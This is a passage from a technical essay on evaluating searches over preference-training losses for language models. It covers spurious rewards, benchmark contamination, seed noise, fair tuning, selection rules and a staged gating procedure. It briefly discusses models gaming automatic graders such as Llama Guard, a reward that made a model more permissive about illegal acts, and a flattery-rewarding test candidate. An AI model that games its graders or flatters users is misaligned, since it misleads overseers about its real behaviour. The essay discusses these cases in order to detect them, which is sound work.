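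Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. This supports the memorisation account, but the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in involving only long calculations, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses.

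Memorisation can't be the only cause, because *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, for which it almost never wrote code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) defends the memorisation account for Qwen and identifies layers that switch the model to recalling answers. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

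In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 with random rewards, using newly generated maths problems to avoid leaks. The random rewards did little for checkpoints from general pretraining, but sometimes produced large gains in later checkpoints, taken after OLMo had started training on more selective, task-focused data.

To separate the effect of the base model from that of the rewards, they compared a checkpoint from the end of the first stage with one from early in the second. They trained each 16 times on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Everything else was identical, so the difference must come from the checkpoints.

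Results varied widely between runs. When the later checkpoint was trained on answers written by the earlier one, it gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A search that kept only the best run would have recorded a 66.5-point gain for a random reward.

### What a correct answer key leaves open

Checking answers against a key can show that a model gets more of them right after training, but not why. If a search runs only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a candidate objective that makes the model write more code will score well without any grading errors. On Llama, the same objective may do nothing or make the model worse.

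The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and using spurious rewards as a control. For example, if a new algorithm beats GRPO by 4 points with correct rewards and also by 4 points with random ones, its advantage probably doesn't come from learning which answers are right. A search over preference losses could use a similar control, choosing the preferred answer in each pair at random. Either control needs several seeds, given how much Mao and colleagues' runs varied.

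A team should also check the base model for memorised test problems before training it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with a small Qwen model that had trained on test problems. Before reinforcement learning, a detection method ranked a leaked problem above a clean one about 91% of the time. After 280 steps, the method did little better than chance.

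### Twenty preference losses, five runs each

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Li trained the model five times with each loss and tested it on GSM8K. DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, and the worst, SimPO, averaged 38.2%. After correcting for 19 comparisons, Li found that no variant was significantly better than DPO and only SimPO was significantly worse, and concluded that the apparent gains over DPO were noise.

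That conclusion is too strong. The paper claims that five runs per loss give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point lead. With this much noise and the corrected threshold, they give that chance only if the lead is at least 5.5 points.

The results suggest that some of the differences between losses are real. Without the two worst variants, the averages of the remaining 18 losses have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while the noise in a five-run average is about 1.1. By Hu and Tang's formula, about four-fifths of ORPO's lead over the average of this group would be real. A real gain is plausible because ORPO combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning, which also beat DPO on its own at this size. These estimates are rough, because a software bug kept the data in the same order across seeds in many runs, which may have hidden some of the noise.

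The ranking also changed with the size of the model, as these GSM8K scores show.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO (squared loss) | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO (single answers marked good or bad) | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO (no reference model) | 38.7 | 85.8 |

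SimPO went from last to first, but much of its lead at the larger size comes from formatting. These scores count an answer only if it follows the required format. With more flexible answer extraction, supervised fine-tuning gains 3.9 points and SimPO loses 4.9, leaving them almost level at 80.3% and 80.9%. Because of the software bug, the larger model's results also amount to one run per method.

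The effect of the loss nearly disappeared on a harder test. When Li tested five methods at the smaller size on the MATH benchmark, their scores differed by only 0.54 points, less than the standard error of a single score.

*CaveBench* (2026) also compares the methods on a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, which has to reconstruct a sequence of physical events. SimPO scored 57.2% in both runs, while KTO scored 47.8% and 50.3%. The gap between the methods is well above the variation between runs, and SimPO also did better in Li's results at 7 billion parameters. But on questions with four events, KTO's two runs differed by 6.5 points. All these models belong to the Qwen family, so neither comparison shows whether the rankings would hold on Llama or OLMo.

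### Tuning the baseline on every model

Differences between losses may come partly from their settings. Li used default settings throughout, including a β of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, so the same β has a different effect in the two losses. Better settings might have improved SimPO's result on the smaller model.

Tuning can also favour a new loss unfairly. *SynPO* (2025) lists one adjustable setting for DPO, two for SimPO and three for KTO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that SimPO and KTO benefit from the extra settings. If a team tries three values for each setting, DPO gets 3 attempts, SimPO 9 and KTO 27. Suppose none of the settings matters and each score has 2 points of noise. By the winner's-curse formula, the best scores would be too high by about 1.7, 3.0 and 4.0 points, so KTO would appear 2.3 points better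 than DPO by luck. The team can avoid this by giving every loss the same number of attempts and retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds.

The team has to repeat the tuning on every base model, because the best β for one may be poor for another. Suppose DPO scores 60% on Llama with the β that suited Qwen, but 64% with a β tuned for Llama. If the team tunes only the new loss for Llama and it scores 63%, it will appear to beat DPO by 3 points, though it is 1 point worse than DPO with a tuned β.

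The baseline also depends on the prompt and on how a program reads the answers. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most reported lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in those evaluations.

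### A grid of candidates and base models

Once the team has tuned DPO on each model, it can record each candidate's gain over DPO in a grid. The gains here are invented and are given in percentage points.

| Candidate | Qwen | Llama | OLMo | Average gain | Worst gain | Rank on each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −1 | +1 | 3.0 | −1 | 1, 3, 3 |
| B | +2 | +2 | +2 | 2.0 | +2 | 3, 1, 2 |
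| C | +3 | +1 | +3 | 2.3 | +1 | 2, 2, 1 |

A has the highest average gain, B has the highest minimum gain, and C has the most stable rank. A's average depends almost entirely on Qwen, so A may rely on something peculiar to that model. A could still be the right choice for a team that will only train that Qwen model, if the gain also appears on new test problems. B and C are better choices for an objective that other people will use on other models.

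The grid doesn't show which of those two is better. If each entry comes from one run of the candidate and one of DPO, and each run has 1.5 points of noise, B's one-point lead over C on Llama would reverse about a third of the time, and the ranks would change with it. The worst measured gain also tends to be too low, because taking the minimum favors results that noise pushed down. If B's true gain were 2 points on every model, its expected worst gain across three such comparisons would be only about 0.2.

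### Larger models and other families

Testing a candidate on a larger model from the same family checks whether its advantage holds as size increases. It is a weak test of whether the advantage depends on traits specific to that family, because the two models probably trained on much of the same text. For example, both sizes of Qwen2.5-Math write useful code, and random rewards helped the larger one more. A candidate that wins by encouraging code could therefore also win on the larger model.

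Testing on a model of similar size from another family is more likely to expose that problem, but it doesn't test the effect of size, which reversed SimPO's position in Li's comparison. Success on a model that differs in both family and size is strong evidence, but if the candidate fails there, as one of the April study's methods did on Claude Sonnet 4, the team can't tell which difference was responsible.

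Training each of three models five times with DPO and five times with each of three finalists takes 60 runs, or about 30 hours at the speed of the DiscoPOP search, not counting tuning. If the team uses these runs to choose among the finalists, it needs to test the winner on a held-out model from yet another family.

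## Combining the signals into one selection procedure

A team that uses judges, answer keys, gates and several base models has many numbers for each candidate objective, and they will rarely rank the candidates the same way. The team needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can affect which candidate wins.

### Four rules and three candidates

The table shows three invented candidates, scored out of 100. The old objective scores 60 on all three measures.

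| Candidate | Helpfulness | Honesty | Capability | Average | Geometric mean | All scores at least 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 45 | 70 | 70.0 | 66.9 | No |
| B | 68 | 70 | 69 | 69.0 | 69.0 | Yes |
| C | 80 | 62 | 61 | 67.7 | 67.1 | Yes |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, it ranks the candidates by their average score, so A wins. The weights determine how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. Here one point of helpfulness makes up for one point of honesty, so A wins despite being 25 points less honest than B because it is 27 points more helpful. Small changes to the weights can change the winner. If the weight on honesty rises from 33% to 37% and the other two measures share the rest equally, B wins.

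The geometric mean selects B. A point raises this mean more where a candidate is weak, so A would need about two more points of helpfulness to offset the loss of one point of honesty. Using the geometric mean therefore means valuing balance over excellence in one area. The result also depends on where zero is set. If the team counted only progress beyond the old objective's 60, much as Anthropic's August study did with the untrained model's scores, A's total would be zero.

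A team can also reject every candidate that scores below 60 on honesty or capability, then pick the most helpful of the rest, which is C. High helpfulness can't make up for an honesty score below 60. B's eight-point lead over C in honesty makes no difference, because both pass the limit. Raising the honesty limit to 63 would make B the winner.

One candidate beats another if it scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains every candidate that no other candidate beats, which here includes all three. Finding the set doesn't require an exchange rate between measures, but someone will still need one to make the final choice. The rule also eliminates fewer candidates as the number of measures grows. If 100 candidates had random, unrelated scores, the Pareto set would contain about 14 of them on average with three measures and about 44 with five.

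For a loss that will train an assistant, the easiest rule to defend is to reject any candidate that misses set limits, then rank the rest by one score. The team can publish the limits before it sees any results, and outsiders can check whether the winner met them.

### EvoPref: a search over three measures

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds its search around the Pareto set. It evolves adapters, small sets of extra weights for a fixed language model (here Mistral-7B), instead of losses. The same selection method could work for losses, but each candidate would then need its own training run.

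EvoPref keeps a population of 32 adapters for 50 generations. In each generation, all the adapters answer the same 256 prompts. A reward model scores the answers for helpfulness, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, scores them for harmlessness. The honesty score is accuracy on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

The program then sorts the adapters into layers. The first layer is the Pareto set, the second is the Pareto set of the remaining adapters, and so on. To choose a parent, the program draws two adapters and takes the one in the earlier layer. If both are in the same layer, it takes the one whose scores differ more from its neighbours' scores, which keeps the population varied. It makes new adapters by changing the parents at random, and sometimes mixes in an adapter from an archive. The archive divides each of the three scores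 into ten bands, which gives 1,000 cells, and keeps at most one adapter per cell. The final archives held 187 adapters on average.

The table shows median results over 30 runs of each method, all with the same compute budget. The weighted-sum search gave helpfulness a weight of 40% and the other two measures 30% each.

| Method | RewardBench (%) | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA (%) | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
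| DPO | 74.9 | 7.51 | 51.8 | 89.2 |
| ORPO | 75.0 | 7.58 | 51.5 | 89.7 |
| Weighted-sum search | 74.0 | 7.43 | 51.1 | 88.8 |
| EvoPref | 75.5 | 7.62 | 53.3 | 91.2 |
| EvoPref, adapter chosen for safety | 74.8 | 7.53 | 54.9 | 93.8 |

EvoPref beat the weighted-sum search on all four tests, but the two searches also used different evolutionary algorithms, so the selection rule may not explain the whole difference. EvoPref's leads over ORPO are small, but 30 runs per method make them more credible than a single run would. A Pareto set still requires someone to choose an adapter. In the last row, choosing one for safety raised the share of safe answers by 2.6 points and slightly lowered the RewardBench and MT-Bench scores.

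The paper's main claim is about variety. EvoPref exceeded 60% accuracy on 82.5% of 50 groups of prompts, compared with 70.0% for ORPO. But the paper's theory defines this share, called coverage, for a whole set of solutions, which probably favours EvoPref's archive of 187 adapters over a single model. The theory also gives less support than the paper claims, because its formula for the minimum expected coverage gives 33% with the paper's own settings, not the stated 80%.

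Automatic graders produced most of this evidence. GPT-4 graded MT-Bench, and Llama Guard scored harmlessness during the search and safety afterwards, so an adapter that exploited Llama Guard's errors would have scored well both times. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic measures are imperfect and that they ran no human evaluation. The final TruthfulQA test also included the 100 questions used in the search. HarmBench provides better evidence because its prompts played no part in the search. On HarmBench, the adapter chosen for safety gave 91.2% safe answers, and ORPO gave 86.4%.

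### Is the search worth running?

A good selection rule cannot help if the differences between candidates are smaller than the noise. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) used a language model to rewrite the loss for training a hotel search ranker. Their procedure kept a Pareto set over relevance, bookings and revenue, and its scores rose steadily. But on 60,000 held-out searches, the best new loss beat the starting loss by only 0.0002 on a relevance scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within chance. Random changes to the loss did as well or better, and ordinary tuning of the standard method beat both.

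Most loss components changed the relevance score by less than 0.005, which is smaller than the selection score's margin of error of 0.007 to 0.009. Enlarging the scoring set from 1,600 to 6,000 queries halved the noise and tripled the gain that remained on held-out data. When the language model could change the whole ranking system instead of only the loss, the same kind of search found real improvements.

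Patel and Patel therefore recommend checking, before any search, that one hand-built candidate beats the baseline by a set multiple of the noise, which was 2.5 in their case. In Li's comparison of preference losses, ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points on GSM8K. With five runs of each, the margin of error was about 2.1 points, so the lead was only twice the noise. Eight runs of each would pass the check if the lead stayed the same, but the lead may shrink because ORPO was the best of 19 variants.

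### A staged procedure for 100 losses

Suppose the check succeeds and a team has 100 candidate losses to compare with DPO. The procedure below applies a series of pass/fail gates and then one score, starting with the tests that need the least compute. No published study seems to have tested such a procedure from start to finish on losses for language models, so this is an illustration, and the number of losses that pass each gate is invented. A full training run takes four GPU-hours, as in the DiscoPOP search.

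| Stage | Losses before and after | What the team measures | Cost | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code checks and short runs | 100, 20 | Whether the code works and the loss is new; one judge's grades | 65 GPU-hours, 26,000 grades | Broken code, duplicates, losses that ruin the model |
| 2. Repeated seeds | 20, 6 | Checkable tasks; two judges' grades | 504 GPU-hours, 40,000 grades | Lucky runs, quirks of one judge |
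| 3. Gates | 6, 4 | Five safety and honesty gates, one capability gate | 56 GPU-hours, 67,000 grades | Harm that the main score misses |
| 4. Replication | 4, 2 | Results on two other base models; an unseen judge's grades | 240 GPU-hours, 18,000 grades | Reliance on one base model or on the first two judges |
| 5. Human comparison | 2, 1 | Blind votes against DPO | 220 hours of voting | Gains that only judges notice |
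| 6. Sealed audit | 1, 1 or 0 | New tests, new voters and new training runs | 40 GPU-hours, 110 hours of voting | Overfitting to the earlier stages |

The first stage starts with code checks like those of Gu and colleagues, and also looks for duplicates. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched for rules that update a model's weights, using a program that recognised when two pieces of code did the same calculation. By the end of the search, about 89% of new proposals duplicated ones the program had already scored, so it didn't have to score them again. For a preference loss, a program can find duplicates by comparing the curves of f over a range of ρ. Suppose 20 losses fail these checks. The other 80 and DPO each get two runs at a tenth of the normal length. The team keeps the best 16 of the 80, plus four drawn at random from the other 64.

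In the second stage, the team tries three values of β for each loss, including DPO, then trains three new models with the best value. Using only these new models to compare the losses, the team drops any loss that reduces accuracy on the checkable tasks and ranks the rest by the judges' average grade.

For the gates, the team trains two more models with each remaining loss and two more with DPO, bringing each to five. It applies the non-inferiority rule with a margin of 5 points, splitting each gate's 1,600 prompts among the five models. A loss as good as DPO passes all six gates about 80% of the time if training runs vary by 1.5 points and the two losses give different results on a fifth of the prompts.

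The fourth stage repeats the tuning and the three new runs on Llama and OLMo models. The team keeps the two losses with the highest minimum gain over DPO across the three base models, as long as the unseen judge also prefers them to DPO. Voters then compare each finalist with DPO, with enough votes to detect a 55% win rate. If neither finalist beats DPO, the team keeps DPO.

In the sealed audit, the team trains five new models with the winning loss and five with DPO. It scores them using tests and voters that have played no part so far. The team uses the result only to decide whether to adopt the loss. Auditing the runner-up would require another set of sealed tests.

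The procedure takes about 905 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour. The grades add $1,500 if each costs one cent, and the voting adds $9,900 at $30 an hour. The total is about $14,000, not counting the researchers' time or the work of writing the sealed tests. Voting accounts for 70% of this, even though voters see only two of the 100 losses.

### The best loss may fail early

Successive halving, a standard way to tune machine learning models, drops weak candidates after short runs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example that starts with 81 candidates, where each round discards two-thirds of those remaining and trains the rest three times as long. But *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the method can discard the best candidate if rankings after short runs differ from those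 after long ones.

The risk depends on the correlation between short-run and full-run scores. If both follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8, the best of 80 losses has about a 95% chance of being in the top 16 after the short runs. At a correlation of 0.4 the chance is about 55%, and with no correlation it is 20%. *PriorBand* (2023) classes tuning problems as highly correlated if the rankings after a tenth of the full training have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the final rankings. The correlation may well be lower for preference losses. DiscoPOP's first updates push the model towards the rejected answers, so its score after a short run could be misleadingly low. Using smaller models instead of shorter runs has a similar risk, as SimPO's move from last place to first in Li's comparison shows.

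If the four random losses do as well in the second stage as the 16 that the team chose, the short runs were probably no better than choosing at random. But four losses are too few to show that the team missed no good ones. Even if none of the four is good, up to half of the 64 could still be good at the 95% confidence level. With 14 random losses, that limit falls to 11 of the 64, and training the ten extra losses costs about $720.

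The team can also rank the losses it stopped earlier against the current ones and readmit those that rank well, as *FlexHB* (2024) proposes. Or it can skip the short runs and give all 80 working losses the full second stage. This costs about $4,100 more in training, which a team working with models of this size can probably afford, but early elimination is hard to avoid for much larger models.

The search for weight-update rules used a gentler version, in which rules that did well on small tasks moved on to tasks ten times as large, and those that beat the baseline there moved on to tasks a hundred times as large. These later tests were needed because every search reached a point where scores on the small tasks kept rising while results on larger tasks got worse. The winning rule, Lion, later beat a standard rule on many much larger tasks, although the difference was not significant on some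 large language datasets. The study did not measure how many good rules the early rounds discarded.

### Gates may favour cautious changes

A loss that trains nearly the same model as DPO will pass most comparisons with DPO. A loss that changes the model a lot might improve five behaviours and fail on a sixth, so gates can leave a team with only small, safe changes. Some of this caution is reasonable, because the team may use a new loss to train many later models. The team can keep rejected losses in an archive, as EvoPref does with its adapters, so later proposals can build on their strengths. It should publish the best rejected loss next to the winner, so readers can see which improvements the gates ruled out.

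The team can test whether the gates are too strict or too lenient by planting candidates of known quality. *Cortex* (2026) describes such a test of a gate for the skills and rules that coding agents use. The gate accepted none of 20 placebos, which should have no effect, and none of three harmful rules. However, the scoring program marked all three harmful rules for another run instead of rejecting them.

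For preference losses, a placebo could be DPO under another name. If the gates often reject it, they are too strict. Any lead it shows over DPO in the second stage is due to noise. A harmful candidate could be DPO with extra weight on pairs in which the preferred answer flatters the user. To test whether the gates block improvements that change the model a lot, the team also needs a loss that produces such an improvement, which is much harder to find.

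### Every stage may share a blind spot

All six stages measure behaviour that someone thought to test. If a loss makes the model worse in a way that no gate covers and neither judges nor voters notice, it can pass every stage.

A partial remedy is to look for changes without deciding in advance what they are. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) compares a model's answers from successive points in its training. A language model proposes descriptions of what is changing, such as "answers become shorter", and the method keeps the one that best explains the training reward. It then looks for patterns in the part of the reward still unexplained. In a case study on safety training, the method showed that the reward was making the model more permissive about illegal acts, a change that other methods rarely detected.

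This method needs an explicit reward, so a team would have to adapt it to preference losses, for example by explaining the judges' grades instead. Language models also propose and check the descriptions, so they may miss what the judges missed. Before the sealed audit, people should therefore read a sample of conversations from the winner and from DPO without a list of faults to look for. They might notice a change that no test covers, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the GPT-4o update. They would probably also miss a fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000.
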